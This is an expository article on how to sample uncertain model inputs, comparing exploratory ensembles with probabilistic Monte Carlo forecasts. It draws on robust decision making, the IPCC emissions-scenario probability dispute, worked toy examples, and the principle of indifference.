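# Sampling Model Inputs Evenly or by Probability: Exploratory Ensembles and Monte Carlo Forecasts

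## Two ways to run a model many times

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates how a system would behave under a given set of assumptions. Engineers simulate burst pipes, economists tax changes, and climate researchers the climate of the coming century. The program needs starting numbers, and nobody knows the true value of some of them, such as the roughness of a pipe or how fast a technology will get cheaper. These uncertain quantities are the model's inputs.

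A run is one execution of the program with one value for every input. A single run on best guesses is unreliable because any of the guesses could be wrong. If a model has six inputs, and each best guess independently has a 60 percent chance of being about right, the chance that all six are about right is 0.6^6, or a little under 5 percent. So analysts run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different values and study the whole set of runs, called an ensemble.

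For each input, the analyst usually starts with a plausible range, from the lowest to the highest value worth considering, and then needs a rule for how densely to sample each part of it. A probability distribution can serve as that rule. It divides a total probability of one among parts of the range, and the computer draws values from each part in proportion to its share. A uniform distribution gives equal shares to parts of equal width, and drawing from it is called flat sampling. A triangular distribution concentrates the draws around a peak, and their density falls linearly on either side.

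In a Monte Carlo forecast, the share of runs that use particular input values reflects how likely the analyst thinks those values are. The analyst draws every input from a distribution that represents a belief, and if 30 percent of the runs end in a loss, reads that as a 30 percent probability of a loss. In exploratory modelling, the analyst spreads runs over the plausible ranges, often evenly, to learn which assumptions lead to which outcomes, without claiming how likely any of them is.

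### Where the two practices come from

The Monte Carlo forecast is the older of the two. Its name, taken from the casino, refers to the random draws. The management consultant David Hertz described an early business version in a 1964 article, according to *Brief Biography*, a profile by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. His method was to list the costs and incomes that determine whether an investment is profitable, give each one a distribution, and sample them repeatedly. In a later printing, *Risk Analysis in Capital Investment*, Hertz (1979) presented the method as an improvement because a manager could compare the probabilities of various rates of return.

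Climate economics uses the same procedure on a grander scale. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, describe how analysts put distributions on quantities such as the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases or the damage that warming would do, sometimes after interviewing leading experts, and push those distributions through a joint model of economy and climate. Out comes a likelihood for each of the model's many futures. (The three describe this mainly in order to argue against it for long-range policy.)

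Exploratory modelling grew out of frustration with military simulation. Steven Bankes worked at RAND, an American policy research institute, on an Army project about the value of intelligence and electronic warfare. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) tells a fable in which the Joint Chiefs commission the ultimate combat simulation. The simulation has several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of input values. Setting up a case takes so long that the staff can run only a few. Critics find unrealistic outputs, revisions introduce bugs, and the project eventually becomes too unwieldy to continue, so work begins on a successor.

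He argues that size alone can't be the problem, because some enormous models work very well, such as digital wind tunnels and codes for nuclear explosions. Experiments can test those models. Nobody can repeat a world war to test a combat model, but the builders of combat models still treated them as predictive.

When nobody can check a model, Bankes proposed treating each run as a computational experiment. A run yields information about the model itself, by showing how the system would behave if the guesses in that run were correct. The analyst then looks for conclusions that hold across all the plausible models and input values, which is a search problem. Since the analyst can't run every case, the sampling strategy should look for critical ones, such as the worst outcomes or the cases in which spending money makes a difference. Bankes also allowed for the other practice. He granted that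 a mathematically rigorous sampling scheme is possible when analysts know the statistical properties of every input and the output responds to them in a well-behaved way, but he didn't think this was usual in policy work.

The journal article that followed, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), defined exploratory modeling as "using computational experiments to assist in reasoning about systems where there is significant uncertainty".

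"Significant uncertainty" is vague, and ten years later Lempert and colleagues set out a sharper condition. Deep uncertainty, in their definition, is a situation in which the analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- which model describes how the main forces interact;
- which probability distributions belong on the inputs;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

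The second item bears directly on sampling. Disagreement is enough for a situation to qualify, even if each party holds definite probabilities, as long as nothing settles whose probabilities are right.

Whether a quantity is deeply uncertain also depends on the question. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* gives the example of a river's flow. A century of measurements helps a lot in estimating the distribution of past flows, though it will include few of the rarest floods. The record is a much poorer guide to the flow in 2055, after decades of changing climate and water use, and the chapter classes that flow as deeply uncertain. *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation* (Maier, Guillaume and colleagues, 2016) reports a looser definition, which covers cases where analysts can list the possibilities but are not able or *willing* to rank them by likelihood.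 Under that definition, deep uncertainty is partly the analyst's decision, which seems to match how the label is used.

Lempert and colleagues built on these ideas to develop a method called robust decision making. The analyst assembles a wide ensemble of futures, tests policies against it, and uses a computer to search for the conditions under which each policy fails. The method favors a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of the futures over one that is best only if a particular forecast comes true.

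### Spreading the runs

In *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling*, Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018) found that a common way to build an exploratory ensemble is to set a lower and an upper bound for each input, then sample each input uniformly and independently between them. Choosing the bounds takes judgement, because very wide bounds use more computing time and produce widely divergent conclusions, while narrow ones may exclude what actually happens.

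Even modest ranges contain infinitely many combinations of values, and the analyst can run only finitely many. *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994), another RAND paper, calls choosing that finite sample the central problem of the method, and concludes that the research strategy needs validating rather than the model.

Purely random draws leave clumps and gaps. Latin hypercube sampling spreads N runs more evenly by cutting each input's range into N slices of equal probability, drawing one value from every slice, and pairing the values of different inputs at random. The method comes from *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a 1979 paper on reactor safety reprinted as McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000). They tested it on a simulation of a rupturing water pipe, using four inputs and only 16 runs per sample, and repeated the test 50 times. Their estimates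 of the average pressure were spread about a quarter as widely as those from plain random sampling. Because the slices have equal probability, they have equal width only when the distribution is flat. The technique therefore suits both exploratory ensembles and Monte Carlo forecasts, and readers can't tell from its use alone whether a study's shares of runs are meant to be probabilities.

### A toy model

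A model with two inputs is enough to show the difference. Some project has a milestone ahead of it, and

$$\text{years to milestone} = \frac{\text{remaining distance}}{\text{yearly progress}}$$

Distance plausibly ranges from 2 to 8 units, and progress from 0.5 to 2 units a year. The fastest run takes 2/2 = 1 year and the slowest takes 8/0.5 = 16 years. In what fraction of runs does the project arrive within 4 years?

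A run arrives in time if its distance is at most 4 times its progress. Hold progress at some value *p*. Then 4*p* lies somewhere between 2 and 8, which happens to be exactly the range of distance. With flat sampling of distance, the share of runs at that *p* that arrive in time is the part of the range below 4*p*:

$$\frac{4p-2}{6}$$

At *p* = 0.5 this is zero, at *p* = 1 it is a third, and at *p* = 2 it is one. Because the expression is a straight line in *p*, its average over all the runs depends only on the average value of *p* (assuming that the analyst draws the two inputs independently). That makes the three cases easy to work out:

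- With flat sampling of progress, the average is 1.25, and the share is (5 − 2)/6 = 50 percent.
- With a triangular distribution that peaks at the low end, the average is (0.5 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 1, and the share is (4 − 2)/6 = 33 percent.
- With a triangular distribution that peaks at the high end, the average is (0.5 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.5, and the share is (6 − 2)/6 = 67 percent.

The shares for other deadlines also change. The method for calculating them is the same, but the arithmetic is a little longer because the line reaches zero or one partway along the range of progress.

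| How the analyst draws progress | Within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular, peak at 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 80% |
| Flat | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Triangular, peak at 2 | 17% | 67% | 98% |

All three cases use the same code and the same two plausible ranges. The meaning of the results depends on whether the sampling density was chosen to explore the possible input values or to express how likely they are believed to be.

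If the triangles represent beliefs, a forecaster who thinks slow progress is more likely than fast progress, exactly as the first triangle describes, should give the project a one in three chance of arriving within four years. A colleague who favours the second triangle should give it a two in three chance. These forecasts contradict each other, at least one of the forecasters is badly calibrated, and each should explain to the other why they chose their triangle's shape.

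If the density is only a search plan, the finding is the line that separates the runs that arrive in time from the late ones. This line, where distance equals 4 times progress, is the same in all three ensembles. A project that progresses at 1 unit a year makes the deadline only if the distance is 4 or less, and one that has 6 units to go needs a rate of at least 1.5. An explorer might even sample unevenly on purpose. Someone who wants to know what could rescue a slow project has good reason to draw most runs from the slow end, as the first triangle does, and someone who wants to locate the line precisely would draw more runs near it. Either choice changes the share of runs that arrive in time, but that doesn't matter for these purposes.

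The shape of the sampling distribution doesn't determine whether an ensemble is exploratory or a forecast. A person can believe that every rate of progress between 0.5 and 2 is equally likely, and for that person 50 percent is a forecast. McKay and colleagues did something similar with their pipe: they sampled all four inputs flat over given ranges and treated those flat distributions as the known probabilities of the inputs. An exploratory modeller might draw the same values because no agreed distribution exists. The two ensembles would contain identical runs, so the reader has to find out from the analyst what the density was for.

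Analysts do not always distinguish clearly between the two approaches. In *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong*, Pruyt, Auping and colleagues describe a run in exploratory terms, as an experiment that shows how the world would behave if certain guesses were correct. But they also list forecasting among the uses of such ensembles. During the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, they sampled a set of models across a large space of uncertain inputs and calibrated them loosely. By 4 November 2014 they had what they call an ensemble prediction of between 17,000 and 40,000 cases by the end of the year. They attach no probability to that range, so it is hard to judge how unlikely 45,000 cases would have been.

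## Should the analyst state probabilities at all?

Many analysts think a range like the one for Ebola cases should come with a probability, and that whoever built the model should supply it. Others think that on some questions nobody can justify a probability, and that inventing one does more harm than giving none.

The argument for leaving likelihoods out has four premises:

1. On deeply uncertain questions, no agreed distribution exists.
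2. An analyst who picks a single distribution anyway hides the disagreement and makes the results look more certain than they are.
3. If beliefs decide where the runs go, few runs land in the regions that the analyst thinks unlikely, and a policy may fail in exactly those regions.
4. People can settle many decisions without likelihoods.

Supporters of stating probabilities argue that anyone who chooses between two options, each better in some futures, gives some futures more weight than others, even if nobody writes the weights down. Readers also tend to invent their own probabilities when the analyst gives none. If the analyst writes the probabilities down, other people can criticise them, update them as evidence arrives, and score them once the outcome is known.

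### The emissions scenarios of 2000

Climate researchers argued publicly about whether to state probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). The contributors used six computer models to build 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions over the 21st century, and declined to call any of them more likely than another. In its next full assessment, the IPCC projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C from 1990 to 2100 without climate policies, but gave no probability for any part of that range.

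The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. The IPCC (2007) later summarised this side of the dispute as holding that experts should weight the scenarios, because decision-makers will otherwise do it themselves without the techniques for controlling bias in subjective judgements. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal that July. The IPCC places them among those who think that the models, the parameter values and their interactions are so contested that probabilities obtained from experts may misdescribe the uncertainty.

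Later that month, the climate modellers Wigley and Raper supplied probabilities anyway, in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. They agreed with Schneider that a bare range could mislead. They picked five uncertain inputs: emissions, climate sensitivity (the eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubles), the carbon cycle, the effect of aerosols, and how fast the ocean mixes heat downwards. They gave equal weight to 35 SRES emissions scenarios. The IPCC had never attached a confidence level to its customary sensitivity range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, so they assumed a 90 percent chance that it contained the true value.

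They then cut the distribution for sensitivity into 25 equally probable slices and the distributions for the other three physical inputs into 5 slices each. Taking the middle value of every slice and running every combination required 35 × 25 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 109,375 runs. Their percentiles for warming between 1990 and 2100, in °C, were:

| Assumptions | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
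| Emissions and sensitivity uncertain, flat distribution for sensitivity | 1.74 | 3.18 | 4.95 |
| Same, with a log-normal (single-peaked, skewed) distribution | 1.71 | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Log-normal, all five inputs uncertain | 1.68 | 3.06 | 4.87 |

The 90 percent interval for warming was about 1.7 to 4.9 °C. The probability of warming above the IPCC's upper figure of 5.8 °C was 0.6 percent, and that of warming below 1.4 °C was 1.7 percent.

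This calculation shows that the top of the range is less likely than the middle, which the range alone did not show. Reaching 5.8 °C takes both very high emissions and a very sensitive climate, and that combination is rarer than either extreme alone. Similarly, a total of 7 on two dice is six times as likely as a total of 12, even though every face is equally likely. A reader who took every part of the range from 1.4 to 5.8 °C to be equally likely would have been wrong on almost any reasonable view of the inputs, and on this point at least Schneider seems to have been right.

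The exact 0.6 percent is harder to defend because it depends on giving all 35 scenarios equal weight. Wigley and Raper did this because SRES named no most likely scenario, but declining to rank the scenarios is different from believing that each has a 1 in 35 chance. They conceded that the assumption needed more investigation and suggested that the high-emission scenarios might deserve less weight, since governments fighting ozone pollution could reduce the warming influence in some of them, and climate damage might hold back the economic growth behind them. They also noted that the scenarios were not designed to span every possibility.

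Wigley and Raper don't break the 0.6 percent down by scenario, but we can illustrate how much the weights could matter by assuming that all of it comes from the five scenarios with the highest emissions. Those five hold a seventh of the total weight, so the average chance of exceeding 5.8 °C within them is 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 percent. Somebody who thinks the five deserve half the weight would get 2.1 percent overall, which is more than three times the published figure but still small. Under this assumption, people could disagree quite a lot about emissions and still agree that exceeding 5.8 °C is unlikely, though they wouldn't agree on its probability to a tenth of a percent.

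The assumed range of climate sensitivity might distort the result more. Andronova and Schlesinger's estimate, based on temperature records since 1856, was much wider than the usual range. Wigley and Raper mentioned this estimate in a note but did not use it. Using it would have made high values more probable in their result.

The dispute continued as some IPCC contributors began working towards consensus distributions for the following assessment, and Nakicenovic and three other researchers wrote an essay against the idea. van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, took a middle course by estimating probabilities within each SRES storyline. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) acknowledged that there was still no consensus distribution for future emissions, then built probabilistic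 projections from a simple calibrated model.

### What robust decision making does instead

In their essay *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues call the usual procedure predict-then-act, which means first agreeing on how likely each future is, then ranking the policies by how well they do on average. They grant that this often works very well, but for climate policy they recommend the reverse, starting from the available policies and asking what could make each of them fail.

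Robust decision making, the method from the RAND book of 2003, puts that into practice. The steps are roughly these:

1. The parties list what they can't control, what they can, how they think the two together produce results, and which results they care about. They do not have to boil those results down to one score.
2. The analyst runs each candidate policy through a large ensemble of futures.
3. For a given policy, the analyst sorts the runs into those that met the goals and those that missed them, and a computer searches for a short description of the misses.
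4. The parties look for hedges, such as a cheap addition to the policy or a warning sign that would trigger a change of course. They send the revised policy back through the ensemble.
5. When no more cheap hedges turn up, the parties compare the weaknesses that remain and decide which they can live with.

The computer's search in step 3 needs some measure of a good description. In slides for a talk, Lempert (2016) names coverage, density and interpretability. Coverage is the share of all failing runs that fit the description. Density is the share of the runs fitting the description that fail. A description is interpretable if it is short enough to think with.

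The toy project shows why the search involves a compromise. Suppose the plan must reach the milestone within 4 years. With flat sampling, it misses that deadline in half the runs. A simple description of the late runs, "progress below 1.25 units a year", has 75 percent coverage and 75 percent density. Adding "and a distance above 5" raises the density to 100 percent, because every such run is late, but lowers the coverage to 50 percent. Now suppose the manager considers hedging with a reserve crew that adds half a unit of progress a year. If the crew works from the start, the plan misses the deadline in only 22 percent of the runs.

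The uncertainties are harder to list for a real river. In 2012, David Groves and Jordan Fischbach, colleagues of the RAND researcher Robert Lempert, helped the US Bureau of Reclamation study the next 50 years of the Colorado River Basin, according to Scientia's profile *Dr Robert Lempert*. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes the work as part of a collaboration among seven states. It led to strategies that combine near-term decisions with guidance on how to change or extend them as the future unfolds.

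Lempert, Groves and Fischbach (2013) also use the Colorado as an example in their working paper *Is it Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?* (a probability density function is the curve that specifies a distribution). Their other example is how policies to cut greenhouse gases should deal with the threat of abrupt climate change. Both decisions combine deep uncertainty with competing values, and they argue that the most common quantitative methods therefore do little to support ethical reasoning. They place robust decision making within the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen's account of public deliberation in *The Idea of Justice*. Sen holds that people with different but reasonable principles can often agree that one arrangement is better than another without first agreeing on what perfect justice would be. Similarly, the seven states might agree on a plan for the river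 without agreeing on how much water it will carry.

Using a single probability distribution could be unfair in both of these cases. If the analyst picks one distribution for the river's future flow, the choice favours whichever state's preferred plan does best under it, and may partly decide the outcome before the negotiators meet. If the analyst gives abrupt climate change a small enough probability, it barely affects the average, and the people it would hurt most may have had no say in choosing that probability.

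But a curve is unfair in this way only if nobody can see or challenge it. An analyst could give the seven states seven curves and show what follows from each. So the ethical argument is a strong objection to the word "single" in the title, but a weaker one to probabilities. *Embedding Some Benefit-Cost Concepts into Decision Support Processes with Deep Uncertainty* (2014) points out that some people hold ethical views that don't allow all the effects of climate change to be added into one quantity. Such people may reject the ranking even if its probabilities are perfect.

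A broader duty might apply to analysts whether or not they state probabilities. Davis (2021), in *A New Ethical Principle for Analysts Who Use Models*, proposes that analysts should routinely show how their results vary with the major assumptions that are uncertain or disputed, changing several at once, and should show clients how to hedge. He thinks listing the assumptions isn't enough because, in his experience, busy officials assume that analysts include a slide full of fine print to protect themselves, and reviewers often delete it. He wants the first chart to show where an option works and where it doesn't. A forecaster who published results under several distributions could satisfy most of this principle.

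### One over n, or a question mark

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing the most good with limited resources, argued about whether the lack of an agreed probability distribution prevents anyone from calculating expected utility. They were responding to *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a post based on a 2022 conference talk, which claims that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning virtually useless. An option's expected utility is the sum of the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, so people can't calculate it if all they have is a list of plausible futures. The post gives the example of artificial general intelligence arriving by 2039, and suggests that a modest person would offer a range of plausible dates and no distribution.

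One commenter on *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* argued that if there are *n* possible outcomes and you can't do better than giving each a probability of 1/*n*, you already have a distribution and the calculation can proceed. In the commenter's view, entering a question mark instead of a probability breaks the whole model for no benefit.

The commenter supported this with an example in which someone must choose between action X and inaction. X leads to an outcome worth +1,000, +500 or −500, inaction is worth 0, and no further information is available. If each outcome of X is assigned a probability of one third, X has an expected value of 1,000/3, or about 333, so the commenter would choose X. The post's author answered that a very risk-averse person might still do nothing.

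The example is a less decisive test of the two approaches than it looks, because nearly every method, including 1/*n*, gives the same sensible answer. Robust decision making often compares options by regret, which is how far each falls short of the best option available in the same future. The largest possible regret is 1,000 for doing nothing and 500 for doing X, so someone minimising the largest possible regret would choose X without using any probabilities. Expected value also favours X for anyone who thinks the bad outcome is less likely than not.

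A commenter raised a better objection to 1/*n*: even odds make sense only when the evidence on each side is the same or exactly balances. Real evidence is lopsided, and people often can't tell which side it favors. If you settle on 50–50 after hearing conflicting witnesses, and then one more credible witness turns up for one side, 50–50 can no longer be right. Yet if you had heard all of them together at the start, 50–50 would have seemed just as natural. The commenter preferred to give a range of probabilities in such cases, and thought it unwise to bet heavily when an arbitrary choice of numbers determines whether a project seems to do good or harm.

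One can check whether the choice of probability determines the sign of the expected value. In the thread's running example, an imaginary researcher, Alice, thinks a project is equally likely to gain 2 billion units of value or lose 1 billion. Her critic supposes that a more careful model gives about a 51 percent chance of success and that her colleague Bob gets 47 percent. The expected value is positive at all three probabilities, and it turns negative only if the chance of success drops below one in three. But the critic also supposes that Alice could imagine having reached probabilities much further from even. If her range of reasonable probabilities extends below one in three, the worry is justified.

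The defender of 1/*n* also asked how saying that a coin has "a 1 to 99 percent chance" of heads differs in practice from saying 50 percent, if you know it is weighted but not which way. For a single even bet, the difference doesn't matter to most people, but it matters a lot to somebody who acts on the worst number in the range. That person would pay at most 1 cent for a ticket worth a dollar on heads, and the same for one worth a dollar on tails. Offered the two tickets separately at 40 cents each, they would refuse both, although buying both would guarantee a 20-cent profit.

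For two tosses, though, the plain "50 percent" misleads. If the coin lands heads either 99 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time, and you think these equally likely, the chance of two heads in a row is about 49 percent. An analyst who kept only the 50 percent figure would treat the coin as fair and calculate 25 percent. A distribution over the coin's possible biases avoids this error, so the example supports stating explicit probabilities, provided that they include the uncertainty about the coin itself.

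Giving each of *n* scenarios a probability of 1/*n* makes the probabilities depend on how many scenarios are listed. The post's author used the example of population growth, where ten values between 0.6 and 1.5 percent get a tenth each, but it is unclear why there should be ten. Adding another scenario would lower the probability of all the others. This is an old difficulty with the principle of indifference, the rule that equal ignorance warrants equal probabilities, and it also arises with continuous ranges.

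Late in the thread, the author mentioned a friend's remark that researchers in this field usually sample uniformly, and the defender of 1/*n* replied that this was basically the original suggestion. They still disagreed about whether to read the ensemble's average as an expected value.

### Overconfidence with and without numbers

Lempert and colleagues see the trouble with a published distribution as partly psychological. They use the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for treating an abstract number as something real. They warn that decision-makers tend to treat any distribution as a true guide to what will happen, and to find the distributions that fit their own values and priorities most credible. Predict-then-act can also appeal to scientists, because it implies that the best analyst reduces uncertainty the most. In *Supporting Climate-Related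 Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still holds that seeking predictions can be counterproductive, and sometimes dangerous, on problems like climate change.

Leaving out probabilities doesn't protect against overconfidence, however. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that long-range projections of energy use and emissions had been systematically overconfident, and that scenarios without probabilities were likely to make this worse. Adding detail to a scenario can't make it more probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true, but to most readers the detailed version feels more probable. The detail also makes it harder for them to think of other routes to the same outcome, so they underestimate how wide the range of outcomes is.

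The NASA Earth Observatory reported a related complaint from Klaus Keller, a geoscientist at Penn State, that scenarios typically don't give probabilities. It also reported his team's finding that the scenarios behind the IPCC's projections were overconfident, a fault that scenarios can have even when they include no probabilities.

This criticism applies more to a handful of detailed storylines than to an ensemble of ten thousand runs, most of which nobody turns into a story. Exploratory modellers could fairly say that they take Morgan and Keith's advice to consider many routes to an outcome more literally than most forecasters do. But the criticism does apply to them at the end of their work, when they turn the computer's short description of the failures into a named scenario for a presentation. An official who hears a vivid description of "slow progress", for example, may overrate its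 chances.

Unlike scenarios, stated probabilities can also be scored against what happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. In the toy model, one forecaster gave the project a one in three chance of arriving on time, and another gave it two in three. If it is late, they score 0.11 and 0.44, while an analyst who published only the dividing line between early and late runs can't be scored. One project proves little, since a good forecaster can score badly by chance, but a few dozen similar projects would show which forecaster to trust.

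Probabilities can be scored against outcomes, but this advantage depends on how often outcomes arrive, and it is weakest on the questions where deep uncertainty is worst. Project managers have many projects and learn the outcomes within a few years. The warming of the twenty-first century happens once, and the people who argued about it in 2001 will not live to see the final score. People can still criticise and update a long-range forecast in the meantime, as they did with Wigley and Raper's equal weights.

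An analyst can also state something weaker than a full probability distribution. In *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections*, Katzav, Thompson and colleagues (2021) discuss imprecise probabilities, which are ranges such as "between 20 and 40 percent", and possibilistic methods, which describe what is possible rather than how probable it is. They prefer the possibilistic methods.

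The two camps are closer than their dispute suggests. Morgan, writing alone, considers the possibility that nobody will adequately model the climate, the economy and the links between them in time. In that case, the task is to build a shared conviction that the industrial countries should act in advance, and to devise robust strategies that adapt as things change. He says this is his own view.

### Thin regions

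Sampling by probability can miss failures in regions the analyst considers unlikely. Suppose a policy fails in a region of inputs to which the analyst assigns a probability of 0.1 percent. If 1,000 runs are drawn from the analyst's distribution, the chance that none lands in that region is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 3,000 runs. If the same region fills 5 percent of the plausible ranges, sampling evenly puts about 50 of 1,000 runs in it, which is enough to start describing what goes wrong.

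Wigley and Raper's calculation, for example, left out the extreme values of its inputs. About 0.6 percent of its 109,375 runs, or roughly 650, produced warming above 5.8 °C. But for climate sensitivity they used the middle of each of 25 slices, so the highest value they ran was the 98th percentile, which works out at about 5.2 °C on their log-normal curve. For the carbon cycle, aerosols and ocean mixing, they used 5 slices each and ran nothing beyond the 90th percentile. That is adequate for a 90 percent interval, but someone looking for the conditions under which a climate policy fails would want to know what happens at more extreme values.

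Flat sampling also covers some regions thinly. If a policy fails only when three inputs are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of flat runs will show the failure. That is the same percentage as before, and real models often have far more than three inputs. A targeted search for failures does better than either kind of sampling.

The analyst can also choose where to send the runs separately from estimating how likely each region is. For example, the analyst can send 5 percent of the runs into a region with a probability of 0.1 percent, study the failures there, and then count each of those runs at a fiftieth of its normal weight when reporting probabilities. So this premise is a good argument against *sampling* by belief alone, but not against stating the belief.

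### Choosing without weights

If one policy does better than another in every run, nobody needs a probability to choose between them. Lempert and colleagues describe a weaker and more useful case, in which policy A beats policy B for everyone who thinks climate sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5 °C than below it. People with very different probability distributions can accept that conclusion. Lempert and colleagues also report a study by Lempert and Schlesinger in which the best near-term strategy for cutting emissions depended mostly on the probabilities of large climate damages and large climate variability, and very little on other uncertainties. Robust decision making produces only a few such probabilities, and they come at the end, after the analyst has found out which ones matter.

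The reserve crew shows where this stops working. Suppose missing the deadline costs 10 million dollars and the crew costs 2 million. Hiring is worth it if the chance that the crew turns a late finish into a timely one is above 2/10, or 20 percent. This chance is 32 percent with the triangular distribution that peaks at slow progress, 28 percent with the flat distribution, and 23 percent with the triangular distribution that peaks at fast progress. All three forecasters should hire the crew, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement about progress. If the crew costs 2.5 million instead, the threshold rises to 25 percent. The forecaster who expects fast progress should then decline and the other two should hire, and the manager can't find out who is right by exploring the same model further.

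Davis compares hedging with house insurance, where the buyer can choose a large deductible or exclude floods. The comparison fairly describes the choices a client faces, but how much cover is worth buying depends on how likely a fire is.

Rules that avoid probabilities also have drawbacks. One commenter on the forum post complained that choosing the policy with the smallest possible regret can mean giving up an enormous gain because of one terrible future, however far-fetched. Dropping far-fetched futures from the ensemble would require someone to judge which ones are too unlikely to keep, which is a judgement of probability. Requiring one option to be at least as good in *every* plausible future avoids this problem, but the same commenter suspected that such a strict test might not rule anything out.

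Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether robust satisficing, the rule that one should choose a policy that does well enough across a wide range of futures, is attractive only because people implicitly assume probabilities when they apply it. There is some reason to think so. The analyst needs a way to measure how wide a range is, and the natural way is to count the runs in which a policy succeeds, which gives every run the same weight. The measures used to describe failures also depend on how runs are weighted. In the toy model, the description "progress below 1.25" has a coverage of 75 percent with flat sampling, and 88 percent if the analyst draws progress from the triangle that peaks at the slow end.

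Lempert and colleagues' approach still requires subjective judgement, since analysts choose the models, the ranges and the policies to test. Lempert and colleagues admit that it is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act, because it makes people decide openly which futures they will remain vulnerable to. They advise critical reviewers to ask which plausible models, input values or alternative policies the analysts left out.

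Robust decision making can still be defended as a heuristic. David Thorstad's essay *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, treats it as a procedure that helps institutions decide well under deep uncertainty. On this view, it doesn't have to compete with expected utility as a theory of what makes a decision right. A water agency could use it for the same reason a doctor uses a checklist, and drop it where something else works better. Lempert and colleagues say that predict-then-act needs less computing, and is probably more useful, when science can firmly bound the problem or when there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once.

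## How an even range carries hidden weights

A count of the runs in which a policy succeeds depends on how many runs the analyst has placed in each region of possible futures. This is true even of flat sampling, which can look neutral because it covers each input's range evenly. The analyst sets the number of runs in each region through four choices: the scale on which a range is even, where the range ends, whether the inputs vary independently, and how many inputs the model has. Any of these can change the share of runs that end badly by a factor of two or more, even if nobody has said what they think is likely.

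### Even on what scale?

The usual justification for a flat distribution is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favor any of them. This works well for a die because its six faces can be counted in only one way, but a continuous range isn't divided into separate cases to count.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem by imagining a factory that makes cubes with sides up to one foot long. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2. But face area, which ranges up to one square foot, describes the cubes just as well. A cube with a half-foot side has a face area of 1/4 of a square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. If every volume is equally likely, it is 1/8.

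The choice affects even a single run on middle values. In an example from Wikipedia's *Principle of indifference*, a cube's side is between 3 and 5 cm. The middle of the range is 4 cm for the side and 76 cm³ for the volume, but a cube with a 4 cm side has a volume of only 64 cm³.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand posed a harder puzzle in 1888. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners touching the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Here are three ways to draw one:

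- Pick two points at random on the circle and join them. The chord is longer if the second point falls on the third of the circle opposite the first, so the answer is 1/3.
- Pick a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Pick a point at random inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord. The chord is longer if the point falls within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

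According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), this is a paradox only for people who expected the principle of indifference to give a single answer. The principle requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference here, and a theorem in the same work shows that every answer from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), a draft defending the classical theory of probability, also denies that the principle is inconsistent. Both may well be right, but an analyst still has to choose a distribution to sample from, and a principle that permits every answer doesn't help with that choice.

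Climate sensitivity shows how much the scale can matter in a real model. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it radiates that much more energy into space. The feedback parameter measures how many extra watts per square metre it sheds for each degree of warming, so the eventual warming S is

$$S = \frac{3.7}{\text{feedback}}$$

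Suppose the plausible range of S is 1 to 10 °C. Feedback then ranges from 3.7 down to 0.37, and a sensitivity of 5 °C corresponds to a feedback of 0.74. What share of the runs has S above 5? The shares below are illustrative arithmetic and nobody's estimate of the climate:

- With sampling that is flat in S, the share is (10 − 5)/(10 − 1) = 5/9, or 56 percent.
- With log-uniform sampling, which gives 1 to 2 as many runs as 2 to 4, it is ln(10/5)/ln(10/1) = 0.693/2.303, or 30 percent.
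- With sampling that is flat in feedback, it is (0.74 − 0.37)/(3.7 − 0.37) = 0.37/3.33, or 11 percent.

All three ensembles cover exactly the same climates. The shares differ because sensitivities from 5 to 10 °C take up more than half of the range of S but only a thin strip of the range of feedback. In terms of density,

$$p(S) = p(\text{feedback}) \times \frac{3.7}{S^2}$$

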